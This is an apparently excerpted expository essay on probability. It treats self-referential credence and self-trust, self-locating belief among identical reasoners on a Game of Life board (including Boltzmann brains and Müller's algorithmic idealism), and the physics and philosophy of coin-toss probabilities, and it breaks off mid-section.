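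Ahrenbach avoids this by dropping positive introspection, so a reasoner can believe something without believing that it believes it. He also rejects the requirement that a reasoner believe all its beliefs to be knowledge, because that would bring positive introspection back. Instead, each of his two logics has a weaker requirement. In one, a reasoner that believes φ can't also believe that it doesn't know φ, and in the other, it can't know that it doesn't know φ.

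This works for belief, but both logics also keep two principles about knowledge, that whatever the reasoner knows is true and that it knows every theorem of the logic. Cieśliński and colleagues point out that the corresponding principles for truth lead to a contradiction known as the Kaplan–Montague paradox, and the same argument applies to knowledge. The argument uses a sentence κ equivalent to "I don't know κ". If the reasoner knew κ, then κ would be true and the reasoner wouldn't know it, so the reasoner doesn't know κ. But that proves κ, so the reasoner does know it. Dropping positive introspection is not enough to avoid this, because the argument never uses it. Since Ahrenbach wants his logics to handle self-reference, he also has to drop one of the two principles about knowledge.

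Cieśliński and colleagues use an axiom system that avoids the paradox because credence one in a claim doesn't guarantee that the claim is true. Adding positive introspection for credence one as an axiom would still cause a contradiction. But a reasoner can safely follow the converse rule that if it is certain that it is certain of φ, then it is certain of φ.

### Trusting a later self

A reasoner can also trust its future beliefs instead of its proofs. In 1984, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that my credence in φ today, supposing that my credence in φ tomorrow will be 0.7, should also be 0.7. The rule fails in some cases, such as when I expect to take a drug that will convince me I can fly. Replacing "tomorrow" with "now" seems to remove these exceptions, and van Fraassen thought this version uncontroversial.

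Yet Cieśliński and colleagues proved that the version about the present contradicts their basic axioms. Let K be the sentence "my credence in K is below one". If we suppose that the reasoner's credence in K is one, the principle requires credence one in K under that supposition, but K is then false. The reasoner must therefore give the supposition probability zero. Since the supposition is equivalent to "K is false", the reasoner has credence one in K. It can prove this about itself from the axioms, so it must also be certain that its credence in K is one, which is the same supposition it gave probability zero.

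Van Fraassen's original principle has a related problem. Suppose a reasoner will learn nothing new between today and tomorrow, so its credences will not change. If it follows the principle and those axioms, it can't be certain that its credences will stay the same.

Logical inductors have a weaker form of self-trust that avoids these results. In the long run, if an inductor supposes that its price for φ on some later day will be above 70 cents, its present price for φ under that supposition is at least about 70 cents. The theorem counts cases near the threshold only in part, so whether a case counts never depends on the last digits of a price. A sentence like K relies on a sharp threshold, which the theorem doesn't use.

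The inductor trusts its later prices, which may be based on more computation, but this trust doesn't imply that those prices are correct. The inductor has much more information about its own beliefs than Ahrenbach's reasoner has about its own, but that information is approximate and improves only in the long run.

Logical inductors can also become confident of limited claims about the consistency of their own axioms. Suppose a logical inductor uses the axioms of S. On day n, it can price the claim that S has no proof of a contradiction in fewer than n symbols, or even 2ⁿ symbols. If S is consistent, this price approaches $1 as n grows. But if the axioms are true, they neither prove nor refute the claim that S has no proof of a contradiction of any length, so the price of that claim settles strictly between $0 and $1.

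### One theorem at a time

Cieśliński and colleagues proved that no consistent system containing their basic axioms can prove that everything it proves has probability one. A reasoner using such a system therefore can't avoid Löb's theorem by making only this weaker claim about itself.

Suppose S did prove the general claim. Let χ be a sentence equivalent to "S proves χ, but χ doesn't have probability one". The claim rules out χ, so S proves that χ is false. By their axioms, S can then prove that χ has probability zero and, by the general claim, that S doesn't prove χ. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so by proving that there is a sentence it doesn't prove, S has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, S is inconsistent.

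The same axioms do allow certainty about individual theorems. Whenever S proves a sentence, it can also prove that the sentence has probability one. It can do this for "8,051 is not prime" and for every other theorem, one at a time, but it can't prove the general statement that it will always be right to do so.

Gödel's theorem doesn't give the reasoner a good reason to doubt individual theorems. The reasoner can't prove that the system behind them is consistent, but such a proof would be poor reassurance, because an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency too. If the reasoner has other reasons to doubt an axiom, it should be less sure of the theorems that depend on it. Self-reference rules out complete certainty about one's own reliability, but it gives the reasoner no reason to doubt that 83 × 97 = 8,051, which requires only a short multiplication.

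## Identical reasoners in different places on one board

Neither of the two identical computers waiting for a glider could tell which one it was, even with a complete description of the board. The same is true of every machine on an infinite board that starts at random, because each has identical copies elsewhere.

### How often a pattern turns up

Suppose each cell of an infinite board starts live or dead with probability 1/2, independently of all the others. A given pattern of n cells, live and dead, then appears at a given place with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For a pattern of 10 by 10 cells, n is 100 and the probability is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A square with 1.1 × 10¹⁵ cells on each side has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ places where the pattern could appear, so on average it contains one copy.

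With probability 1, the whole board contains infinitely many copies of the pattern. If we divide the board into separate 10 by 10 blocks, then however many we have already searched, the probability that the next k blocks all lack the pattern is (1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰)ᵏ, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. The conclusion is still not necessary, since a board with no live cells is one of the possible starts.

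Larger patterns are rarer, but each still appears infinitely many times. Loizeau's computer fits in a region of about 90 billion cells, so a copy of it in a particular state starts at about one place in 10 to the power of 27 billion. Some copies start with a finished calculation in memory, or a diary of events that never happened.

### What a complete description leaves out

The 10-by-10 pattern is far too small to reason, but suppose it could. Its sensor is a dead cell in the middle of its right edge. Three of the sensor's eight neighbours lie outside the pattern, and two of the five inside are live. The sensor becomes live at the next tick if exactly one of the three outside neighbours is live, which happens in three of their eight possible arrangements.

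No finite machine can store a random infinite board, so suppose an oracle gives every copy the state of any cell whose coordinates it supplies. If the reasoner is also logically omniscient, it can work out where every copy is and what every sensor will do. But it can't tell whether its own sensor will light, because all the copies have asked the same questions and received the same answers.

The obvious credence is 3/8. This assumes that every copy deserves equal credence and that it makes sense to speak of three eighths of an infinite number of copies.

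### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga (2004) argued for equal credence. Dr. Evil, safe in a battlestation on the Moon, is planning to destroy the Earth when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force has made a duplicate of him on Earth, who has exactly the same experiences, including reading the same message. If the duplicate doesn't go through the motions of surrendering, the Force will torture him. Elga thinks that each of them should have credence 1/2 that he is the duplicate, and should therefore surrender.

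The argument uses a coin toss unrelated to the duplication. Suppose the reader learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Dr. Evil, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga holds that this gives him no evidence about the coin, so his credence in heads should stay at 1/2. His new credence in heads is P(Evil) / (P(Evil) + P(duplicate)), which is 1/2 only if P(Evil) and P(duplicate) are equal. If he had been 90 per cent sure that he was Dr. Evil, he would now be 90 per cent sure of heads.

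Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, point out that the axioms allow this. Someone who learns "heads and I won the lottery, or tails and I didn't" should become almost certain of tails, although the lottery has no connection with the coin. Elga's step is convincing only if Dr. Evil and the duplicate are already on an equal footing. Jones and Müller take no position on whether they are.

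Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that such principles confuse risk with uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk because he knows the odds, whereas someone with no basis for any odds faces uncertainty and may have no exact credence. Weatherson thinks that uncertainty is our normal condition and that getting from there to risk is "a cognitive achievement". The omniscient Life reasoner has no more facts about the cells to discover, and nothing it knows favours one copy over another. Equal credence is therefore easier to defend here than in most cases of ignorance, although symmetry doesn't supply odds in the way a roulette wheel does.

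### Shares of an infinite number

Equal credence leads to a problem when there are infinitely many copies. If each had credence one in a million, a million and one of them would add up to more than 1, and any other positive credence would also exceed 1 in total given enough copies. Each copy must therefore get credence zero, although the reasoner is certain to be one of them. Jones and Müller conclude that the indifference principle must fail in this case.

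Whether credence zero is acceptable depends on whether the third axiom, which so far has covered only finite numbers of claims, also covers infinite lists of them. Andrey Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its standard axioms, extended the rule to such lists. Under the extended rule, infinitely many zeros add up to 0, not 1. In *Why Countable Additivity?*, Easwaran describes the extension as controversial, though much of orthodox probability theory depends on it. A reasoner that rejects the extension can have credence zero in being any particular copy and credence 3/8 in being one of those whose sensor will light.

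The figure of 3/8 then has to come from a measure, a way of assigning sizes to infinite groups of copies. One measure is density, the value that a group's share of the copies inside a square approaches as the square, centred on any cell, grows. On a random board, the copies whose sensors will light have a density of 3/8 with probability 1.

Other ways of counting give other answers. Both groups of copies are infinite, so a list could alternate between copies that will light and copies that won't without leaving any out. Half the copies on that list will light. On a less uniform board, the answer also depends on the shape of the region used for counting. Suppose copies are equally common everywhere, but only those to the left of a line will light. Counting in larger and larger squares centered on the line gives 1/2, while counting in larger and larger rectangles that extend twice as far to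 the left of the line as to the right gives 2/3.

If the board started at random, there is a good argument for density. Before consulting the oracle, the machine has ordinary empirical uncertainty about the three cells next to its sensor. It knows that they are independent of its own cells, so its credence that the sensor will light is 3/8. The oracle then describes a board on which every pattern is about as common as the machine expected. The description gives the machine no reason to change its credence, and density is the measure that keeps that credence at 3/8.

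### Copies with false memories

At tick 0 nothing has happened yet, so any copy that seems to remember an earlier tick is mistaken. Its memory may, by accident, contain a perfect record of experiments confirming the Life rule. If the copy contained one of the patterns that can exist only at early ticks, it could in principle work out that its memories were false, but otherwise it may have no evidence of this.

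Some copies may have true memories, because a machine that formed by accident could survive for a million ticks or build others like itself. A pattern of a million cells occurs by accident far more often than a machine of 90 billion. If such a pattern could build the machine, copies with real histories might outnumber the accidental ones. But the builder would have to survive in random surroundings, and nobody knows whether anything can. If nothing can, nearly every copy has false memories. It is also unclear how to compare the two groups, because density measures how common copies are at a single tick, and the board has infinitely many ticks.

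Physicists have a similar problem. Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that the observable universe was a chance fluctuation in a much larger and more disordered one. Arthur Eddington pointed out in 1931 that a far smaller fluctuation, just enough to produce a thinking observer, would be much more probable. Cosmologists now call such an observer a Boltzmann brain. In a universe that lasts long enough and keeps fluctuating, Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber observers with real pasts. Nothing random happens on a Life board after tick 0, so any accidents on it come from its starting state.

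### Can a theory undermine its own evidence?

Suppose a machine concludes from its records that the board started at random and that most machines with the same records arose by accident. It should then believe that it probably arose by accident too. But if it did, its records are no evidence of how the board started, and it has lost its reason for believing either conclusion. It has to doubt its entire past, rather than a single record as the earlier proof checker did.

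In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, Carroll (2017) calls theories of this kind cognitively unstable and advises us to give them a prior credence of zero or very close to it. He does not rely on the simpler argument that we would be Boltzmann brains in such a universe, and we aren't. All our evidence that we aren't consists of present experiences and memories, which a fluctuation could also have produced.

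In *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, Page (2017) finds it disturbing that a special principle would be needed when ordinary Bayesian reasoning should be enough. If one theory gives records as orderly as the machine's a probability of one in a million, and a rival gives them one in ten, the records favour the rival by 100,000 to 1. Page admits that these probabilities are hard to calculate. On an infinite random board, every possible record occurs somewhere, so the machine also needs a measure to assign a probability to its own record being orderly.

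Other critics attack the reasoning that leads to Boltzmann brains. One version of this reasoning applies Boltzmann's statistics backwards from the present and concludes that the past was probably more disordered, so our records of an orderly past are accidents. *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument* (2024) argues that the reasoning contradicts itself. Jones and Müller describe John Norton's related argument that anyone who believes they are a Boltzmann brain has no reason to trust the physics that led them to believe it.

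Showing that nobody could reasonably believe a theory doesn't show that it is false. On a random Life board where nothing survives, most copies of a machine would be accidents, and Carroll's advice would lead all of them to reject a true theory. His advice is easier to defend as a policy. Identical machines follow the same policy, but only those that last can make much use of their beliefs, because disorder soon destroys the accidental ones. This justifies a low prior for unstable theories, but not a prior of zero, which no later evidence could raise.

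Jones and Müller question an assumption behind the whole dispute. If M of a reasoner's N copies are Boltzmann brains, the usual argument gives the reasoner a probability of M/N of soon seeing what Boltzmann brains see. This assumption doesn't follow from the laws of physics, which only describe what happens to each copy.

### Starting with the observer

Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, proposes a different rule and makes it fundamental. Instead of starting with a world and asking where the observer is, he starts with the observer's present state and postulates a probability for its next one. In his simplest model, a state is a finite string of 0s and 1s that contains all the information in the observer, conscious or not. Each step adds one bit. The probability that string x continues with bit b is

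P(b | x) = P(xb) / P(x)

Here P is algorithmic probability, which is defined using a universal computer that can't erase its output and runs a program made of random coin tosses. P(x) is the probability that the output begins with x, corrected so that the probabilities of the two possible next bits add up to 1. Strings that a short program can produce are more probable, because random tosses are more likely to generate a short program than a long one. As a run of 1s gets longer, the probability that the next bit is also 1 approaches 1. The exact numbers depend on the choice of universal computer, so Müller counts as predictions only results that hold for all of them.

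He then derives the appearance of an external world. For any computable world, with or without chance, there is a shortest program that simulates the probabilities of what an observer there would record. If this program is K bits long, then with probability at least 2⁻ᴷ, the observer's chances approach the ones that world would give it as its record grows. Each extra bit halves this minimum probability, so the guarantee is stronger for simpler worlds. Observers can therefore expect their experience to look as if they lived in a world with simple laws, although the theory doesn't assume that any such world exists.

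On this view, an observer is not located at any of its copies. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, compare asking which copy one is to asking whether the number five is really the number of fingers on the left hand or on the right. But the observer can still ask what it will see next, and Müller answers that its experience will probably continue as normal, however many Boltzmann brains there are.

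This is roughly because a short program can continue an orderly record in the same orderly way. A program that follows the order until now and then switches to noise also has to specify when to switch. If that takes 20 extra bits, it has about a millionth of the shorter program's weight. A Life physicist had to choose its own prior for the hypothesis that the rule changes at tick one trillion, whereas Müller's postulate fixes such priors once a universal computer is chosen.

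The postulate conflicts sharply with counting copies. Suppose the copies at tick 0 remember an orderly past, and their surroundings make each copy's sensor readings vary like coin tosses for the next hundred ticks. Only about one copy in 10³⁰ will see the particular sequence its memories would lead it to expect. A machine should therefore expect noise if it counts copies and order if it follows Müller.

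In a case of repeated duplication, Müller accepts that some copies will see things that make his probabilities look wrong, but replies that you are very unlikely to find yourself among them. He also accepts that an observer's own chances can differ from those that outsiders watching it should assign, and he calls such an observer a probabilistic zombie. An example would be a copy that dissolves into noise on the Life board although its own chances favoured order.

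### A disagreement in print

Kelvin McQueen, a philosopher who believes in an external world, and Müller set out their disagreement in a joint paper in July 2026. McQueen asks what Müller's probabilities are probabilities of. If a self jumps from one state to another, it leaves empty states behind. A relative's self might jump into a Boltzmann-brain state while you kept talking at the dinner table to something that no longer had a self. Such selves could also be counted, and Müller's solution depends on having no such count. If a self is instead a series of connected states, something has to connect them. In ordinary life, continuity in space and time does this, but Müller's states aren't in space or time.

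Müller replies that his theory has no fundamental selves and doesn't need them to make predictions. Physicists use quantum probabilities successfully without agreeing on what they mean. He concedes that his own probabilities need more explanation, because in general nobody can check them by repeating an experiment in public.

McQueen's other objection concerns information that an observer has without being aware of it. Müller gives the example of an insect whose nervous system might register the edge of a table before the insect notices it, which would make falling a likely next state. McQueen suggests that the outer layers of a Boltzmann brain might register the chaos around it in the same way, making disintegration likely. Müller answers that a typical fluctuation has almost no correlation with its surroundings. This holds exactly at tick 0 on a random Life board, because a copy's cells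 carry no information about the cells outside it. After the first tick it no longer holds exactly, because the surroundings have begun to affect the copy's edge.

The work is unfinished. The observers in the simple model never forget anything, whereas a Life machine of fixed size has to overwrite its memory. Müller also acknowledges that observers can't inspect their whole state, so the theory must still explain what they should expect when they know only part of it. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), whose later text connects it to the 2026 exchange, says it is too strong to claim that the approach has eliminated the Boltzmann-brain problem from cosmology.

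### Are these credences probabilities?

A self-locating credence behaves in many ways like any other. It can obey the three axioms, and it responds to evidence. If the sensor stays dead, the machine knows that it isn't one of the copies whose sensors lit. The credence can also guide bets. Identical machines in the same state must make the same bet, so if one copy buys a ticket that pays $1 when its own sensor lights, they all do. At a price of 37.5 cents, the copies in a large square will break even on average.

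But the right price for a bet can depend on what we add up. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put someone to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, should her credence in heads be 1/2, because the coin was fair and she always knew she would wake, or 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads?

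Berry Groisman compared the Sleeping Beauty problem to putting one green ball in a box for each heads and two red balls for each tails. Over many tosses, about half add a green ball, but only about a third of the balls in the box are green. Both numbers are correct frequencies, and the meaning of "credence" doesn't determine which one Beauty should use.

Jones and Müller proved a related result about two people with the same information, for a version with duplicates. If one person's probabilities depend on the number of her copies and the other's don't, no single probability distribution can cover what both will observe. They use the name Restriction A for a theory's failure to supply such a distribution, or even to determine what one observer should expect.

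Outsiders can count how many copies saw a light, but they can't determine by experiment which copy "I" turned out to be. In his talk *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller uses the term "private experiments" for experiments whose outcomes perhaps only the participant can observe, and he wants physics to cover them.

On a Life board, the gap seems to be in the theory of belief, not the physics. The complete history already includes what every sensor does at every tick, so a chance for "my" sensor would add nothing about any cell. The machine lacks a rule for dividing its credence among its copies. If the board started at random, the machine can keep its credence of 3/8 from before it consulted the oracle, since that number began as an ordinary probability. For a few copies on an orderly board, equal credence is reasonable, but the axioms don't require it. For infinitely many copies spread over endless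 ticks, the probability that "my sensor will light" has no definite value until someone chooses a measure.

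## A coin toss in a world without chance

For a machine with endless copies, "my sensor will light" has no definite probability until someone chooses a measure. People who toss coins don't choose a measure, but they expect heads about half the time and get it, even though the launch and the laws of motion determine how each coin lands. Texas Public Radio's *The not so random coin toss* (2004) describes a mechanical flipper that Harvard engineers built for the statistician Persi Diaconis. A coin that it launches in exactly the same way lands the same way, so ordinary tosses vary because people flip coins imprecisely.

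People toss coins differently, though, and nobody trains them to toss alike. Why do they all get nearly the same ratio of heads to tails? And if the launch determines how the coin lands, what does a probability of one half describe?

### Stripes of heads and tails

Keller (1986), in *The Probability of Heads*, worked out the physics of a simplified coin. It has no thickness, starts flat with heads up, turns end over end without wobbling, and lands in something like sand, so it doesn't bounce. The result then depends only on the coin's upward speed u and its rate of spin. The coin stays in the air for about 2u/g seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Multiplying this time by the rate of spin gives the number of turns. The coin lands heads if that number is within a quarter of a whole number, and tails otherwise.

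We can plot every possible toss on a chart, with upward speed along the bottom and spin up the side. The tosses that land heads form thin curved bands that alternate with bands of tosses that land tails. The bands get thinner as upward speed increases, because a longer flight gives a small difference in spin more time to add up.

A coin that rises one foot leaves the hand at about 8 feet per second and spends half a second in the air. Diaconis used a strobe light to measure typical tosses at about 38 turns per second, or 19 turns per toss. At that upward speed, each extra turn per second switches the result, so a coin that lands heads at 38 turns per second lands tails at 39, a difference few people can control with a flick of the thumb.

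### One coin, two tossers

Suppose every toss lasts exactly half a second, so that only the spin varies. Ann's spins are spread evenly between 33.5 and 43.5 turns per second. Ben's spins cover the same range, but how often each speed occurs rises in a straight line from zero at the slowest to a peak at the fastest.

| Spin, turns per second | Lands | Share of Ann's tosses | Share of Ben's tosses |
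|---|---|---|---|
| 33.5 to 34.5 | Heads | 10% | 1% |
| 34.5 to 35.5 | Tails | 10% | 3% |
| 35.5 to 36.5 | Heads | 10% | 5% |
| 36.5 to 37.5 | Tails | 10% | 7% |
| 37.5 to 38.5 | Heads | 10% | 9% |
| 38.5 to 39.5 | Tails | 10% | 11% |
| 39.5 to 40.5 | Heads | 10% | 13% |
| 40.5 to 41.5 | Tails | 10% | 15% |
| 41.5 to 42.5 | Heads | 10% | 17% |
| 42.5 to 43.5 | Tails | 10% | 19% |

Ann gets heads 50 per cent of the time and Ben 45 per cent, a small difference given that three quarters of Ben's tosses spin faster than 38.5 turns per second, compared with half of Ann's. Ben gets less than 50 per cent because his tosses fall in each tails band slightly more often than in the heads band just below it. If the bands were a tenth as wide, he would get heads 49.5 per cent of the time.

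Some spreads of spin rate still give a different ratio of heads to tails. Someone whose spins all fell between 37.6 and 38.4 turns per second would always get heads, as Diaconis's machine can. So would someone whose spins covered the whole range but skipped every tails band. The ratio is stable only for spreads that change little from one band to the next.

### From roulette to Strevens

The idea began with an argument about roulette that Johannes von Kries made in the nineteenth century. If a wheel had equal and extremely small red and black slots, he argued, the ball would be equally likely to land in a slot or in its neighbour, and so in red or black. *On error operators related to the arbitrary functions principle* (2013) recounts that he gave no precise proof and that Henri Poincaré supplied the mathematical argument. If X is the speed of something going round a circle and Y is its starting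 position, its position after time t is tX + Y, minus any complete turns. Poincaré showed that as t grows, the probability of where it will be becomes evenly spread round the circle, as long as the distribution of X and Y is smooth enough. *Poincaré's Odds* (2012) says he aimed to show that the final result does not depend on the starting distribution.

Mathematicians call this the method of arbitrary functions, because the function that describes the starting conditions can be almost anything. Émile Borel, Maurice Fréchet and Eberhard Hopf developed it further. Keller proved a version for coins. The probability of heads approaches 1/2 as the spread of launches shifts towards higher speeds, whatever the shape of the spread, as long as it is continuous. The coin's symmetry can't explain this result, because Keller's coin always starts heads up.

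Strevens, in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, objects that nobody spins a wheel or a coin infinitely fast, so it is unclear why behaviour in that limit should matter to actual spins. He looks only at the speeds people produce. A device is microconstant for an outcome if the same proportion of starting conditions, which he calls the strike ratio, leads to that outcome within any small but not too small range. The strike ratio for red is 1/2 on a wheel with equal red and black sections, and 1/3 if only a third of the sections are red. If the distribution of speeds is nearly flat over any stretch a few bands wide, the probability of red is close to the strike ratio.

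The thin bands also help explain why we can learn so little about one toss from the one before. If Ben gets tired and each toss spins a little more slowly than the last, his spins are far from independent. Even so, heads will be about as common after heads as after tails if pairs of successive spins are also smoothly distributed.

### The wobble and 350,757 flips

Real coins don't turn perfectly end over end. In 2007 Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery predicted that because of this, a coin flipped by hand and caught would land with its starting side up about 51 per cent of the time.

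Their explanation is usually shortened to "the wobble", which explains little. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a psychologist who helped test the prediction, admits in Bayesian Spectacles' *Why Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Side They Started* that he had been giving audiences this explanation without understanding it. After the first turn, a coin carries no record of where it started. Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026), a tutorial Wagenmakers produced with ChatGPT, gives a geometrical answer.

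Imagine an arrow sticking straight up out of the side that faces up at the start. In a perfect end-over-end toss, the arrow sweeps out a vertical circle, so it points upwards half the time. In a wobbly toss it sweeps out a smaller, tilted circle around a fixed axis. This circle still passes through the straight-up position, where the arrow began, but it no longer reaches straight down. More than half of it therefore lies above the horizontal. If ψ is the angle between the arrow and the axis, and lies between 45 and 90 degrees, the share above the horizontal is

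1/2 + arcsin(cot²ψ)/π

The share is 1/2 at 90 degrees, where the coin does not wobble, and about 51 per cent at 80 degrees. Below 45 degrees the coin never turns over, although it may appear to. A vigorously tossed coin may land at almost any point of its circle, so the method of arbitrary functions applies again, with a strike ratio slightly above 1/2.

Su estimates in *Are Coins Fair?* that it takes about 250,000 flips to tell 51 per cent from 50 with any confidence. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025) collected 350,757 for *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started*. Forty-eight people filmed themselves flipping coins of 44 currencies and denominations, some of them in sessions of up to 12 hours. In each run of about 100 flips, they chose the first starting side at random, caught the coin in the hand, and started each new flip from the side on which the last one had landed.

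The coins landed on their starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8 per cent. They landed heads 175,421 times, or 50.0 per cent, because the side that faced up at the start varied. Bartoš and colleagues calculate that someone who knew the starting side and bet one dollar at even odds on each of a thousand tosses would win about $19 on average.

Individual same-side rates ranged from 48.7 to 60.1 per cent. Leaving out the four people above 53 per cent lowered the overall rate only to 50.6 per cent. The bias also seemed to fade with practice, with the estimated same-side rate falling from 51.5 per cent at the start to nearly 50 after around 10,000 flips. This may be because people learned to flip without a wobble, or because they became tired or less attentive. The participants knew the hypothesis. Bartoš and colleagues think it unlikely that anybody manipulated the flips, but they can't rule it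 out.

### Random boards in Life

The Game of Life also produces stable frequencies. Achim Flammenkamp took a census of about fifty billion still and oscillating objects in the ash left by large, randomly filled boards. Blocks and blinkers made up roughly two thirds of them. Beehives, which are still patterns of six cells, were the next most common at somewhat under a fifth. Chance played no part after the boards were filled, yet another set of random boards would give nearly the same shares.

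The share of cells that are live at the end is also stable. For starting densities between about 25 and 50 per cent, it comes out at about 2.9 per cent. Part of the reason is already visible after one tick. Suppose each cell starts live with probability p, independently of the others. There are 56 ways to choose the three live neighbours that make any cell live at the next tick, and 28 ways to choose the two that only keep a live cell alive. The new density is therefore

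56p³(1 − p)⁵ + 28p³(1 − p)⁶

| Starting density | Density after one tick |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8% |
| 25% | 28.6% |
| 37.5% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 27.3% |
| 75% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 0.04% |

A board that starts half full has twice as many live cells as one that starts a quarter full, but after one tick the two are almost equally dense. The formula works only for the first tick, because after that the states of neighbouring cells are no longer independent. Experiments, rather than a proof like Keller's, show what happens later.

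The starting density matters a great deal at the extremes. A board that starts 90 per cent full is almost empty one tick later, because nearly every cell dies of overcrowding. Arrangement also matters. If each 4-by-4 square of the board contains one 2-by-2 block in the same position, a quarter of the cells are live and nothing ever changes. A random board with the same starting density ends up with about a ninth as many live cells. The regular board is like the coin tosser who skips all the tails bands.

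The experiments also used finite boards. On an infinite random board, very rare patterns that grow or copy themselves would exist somewhere from the start, and nobody knows whether they would eventually take over and change the density.

### Where does the spread come from?

In each of these cases, the laws turn a spread of starting conditions into a ratio of outcomes, but the laws alone don't provide the spread. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) identifies this as the main difficulty for the method of arbitrary functions, which has to justify the starting distribution without assuming further probabilities. If we explain the spread of Ben's spins by the spread of his muscle movements, we can then ask what explains that spread, and in a deterministic world we can keep asking until we reach the first state of the universe.

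Philosophers who accept all the physics still disagree about what the half is, mainly because they give different answers to this question.

For Laplace, the spread measures ignorance. His demon would know how every coin will land and would never need a probability. We know only some of the causes, so we use probability to judge how far to trust each outcome given what we know. The flipping data fit this view fairly well. Someone who sees a coin lying heads up before the toss should have a credence of 50.8 per cent in heads, someone who doesn't see it should have a credence of 50 per cent, and neither is wrong about the coin.

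Critics object that ignorance can't make coins land heads half the time, since coins did so long before anyone worked out what people didn't know about them. Laplace's defenders can agree, and reply that the motion of the coins produces the frequency, while probability is how strongly a person ought to believe that a coin will land heads before seeing the result.

Another difficulty is that ignorance is compatible with more than one spread. Mahadevan and Yong, in *Probability, physics, and the coin toss*, ask how thick a coin must be to land on its edge a third of the time. John von Neumann is said to have answered that its thickness should be 0.354 of its diameter. This is correct if every orientation in space is equally likely. But a coin flipped end over end can't reach most of those orientations, and for that coin the ratio is 0.577. Someone who doesn't know how the coin will land could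 use either calculation. The problem is less serious for a thin coin, because the bands give an answer of about 1/2 for every smooth spread.

### De Finetti without objective probability

Bruno de Finetti went further than Laplace and denied that objective probabilities exist, even in a world with random laws. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) recounts his view that a probability is only the betting rate a rational person considers fair.

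He also explained why people with different opinions end up agreeing. Suppose someone thinks that the order of a series of flips makes no difference, so that any two series with the same number of heads are equally probable. De Finetti proved that, for an endless series, this person's credences exactly match those of someone who believes that the coin has a fixed but unknown chance of heads and is unsure of its value. If such people start with reasonably open minds, the same long record will bring their credences together, even if no real chance exists. After the 350,757 flips, a person who began with every same-side chance equally probable would be about 50.77 per cent confident that the next coin would land on its starting side.

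The data also show that the assumption about order can fail, because the bias faded as people practised. This is compatible with de Finetti's view, since a person who suspects a practice effect has different credences and will learn something different from the same record.

Strevens thinks this view postpones the question. If we project our credences onto coins, he asks, what physical facts make that so useful? A follower of de Finetti can answer by citing the bands. Leonard Savage, who shared de Finetti's view of probability, used the method of arbitrary functions to explain why people with very different opinions about a spin agree about its outcome, unless they feel sure of the speed to the second decimal place. This seems a good answer, but it leaves open whether those physical facts, together with reasonable opinion, already amount to something more objective than de Finetti allowed.

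### Only chances of 0 and 1?

David Lewis believed in objective chance but thought that determinism allowed only chances of 0 and 1. His reason was the Principal Principle, a rule connecting chance with credence. If I am certain that the chance of heads is now 50 per cent, my credence in heads should be 50 per cent, whatever else I know about the past. Suppose I also know the laws and the exact launch. In a deterministic world these entail how the coin will land, so the axioms of probability require my credence to be 1 or 0. The chance must therefore have been 1 or 0. On this view, the figure of 50 per cent is a useful substitute for people who don't know the launch.

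Jonathan Schaffer argued in 2007 that an event has some chance of happening only if it could happen given the same past and the same laws. When a determined coin lands tails, no possible world with that past and those laws has it landing heads, so on his view its chance of heads was zero.

Luke Glynn replied in 2010 that both arguments assume a complete description of the past. Sciences such as genetics and the physics of gases describe the world more coarsely, and their laws contain probabilities. "A person flicked a coin upwards" is true in some possible worlds where the coin lands heads and in others where it lands tails. In Glynn's view, the coin has a chance of about 1/2 relative to this level of description and a chance of 0 or 1 relative to the level of exact positions and speeds. Someone who knows the exact launch should use the chance at the finer level. Lewis's side can answer that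 the chance of 1/2 is just what they mean by a substitute, because better information about the past overrides it.

Barry Loewer tried to answer Lewis using Lewis's own account of laws, in which the laws of nature are the summary of everything that happens that best balances simplicity and informativeness. Loewer pointed out that such a summary can include a probability distribution over the world's starting states even if the dynamics are deterministic. In Life, a complete list of the starting states of a trillion cells takes a trillion binary digits, while the statement "each cell starts live with probability 1/2" takes one line. Together with the rule, that statement leads us to expect about 27 per cent live cells after one tick and about 3 per cent much later, neither of which we could infer from the rule alone.

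In Loewer's view, the distribution is part of the best short description of the one history there is, as the Life rule is. It doesn't describe a process that produced the board, so he can accept the natural objection that the board started only once and nothing picked it at random.

Carl Hoefer also bases chances on the pattern of actual events, but he doesn't require them to appear among the laws. A good summary of coin tosses can give heads a chance of 1/2 even if coins don't appear in any fundamental science. Strevens raises a problem for accounts that rely on actual patterns. He imagines a universe in which people draw 10,000 balls from an urn that is half red and half white, and 90 per cent of the balls drawn are red by a fluke. An account that equates the chance with the recorded frequency puts the chance of red at 90 per cent, although 500 more draws would probably have been about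 half red. In another of his imagined universes, 20 of a country's 200 presidents are called James, but nobody would infer that the next president has a 10 per cent chance of being called James.

On more careful versions, the presidents can count as an accident, but Strevens finds it unclear how the urn should be treated. Hoefer's supporters could reply that the best summary covers other urns too, and that an exception for a single urn would make it more complicated. This reply works only if the universe contains enough other urns. In *A Humean Guide to Spielraum Probabilities*, Claus Beisbart explores whether combining such summaries with the bands of starting conditions can overcome the weaknesses of each.

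### Nearly every starting state

Some physicists and philosophers argue that we don't need a full probability distribution over starting states. It is enough, they think, to know that nearly all starting states lead to the frequencies we see. They call a property typical if nearly all starting states share it, and they think a typical property needs no special explanation.

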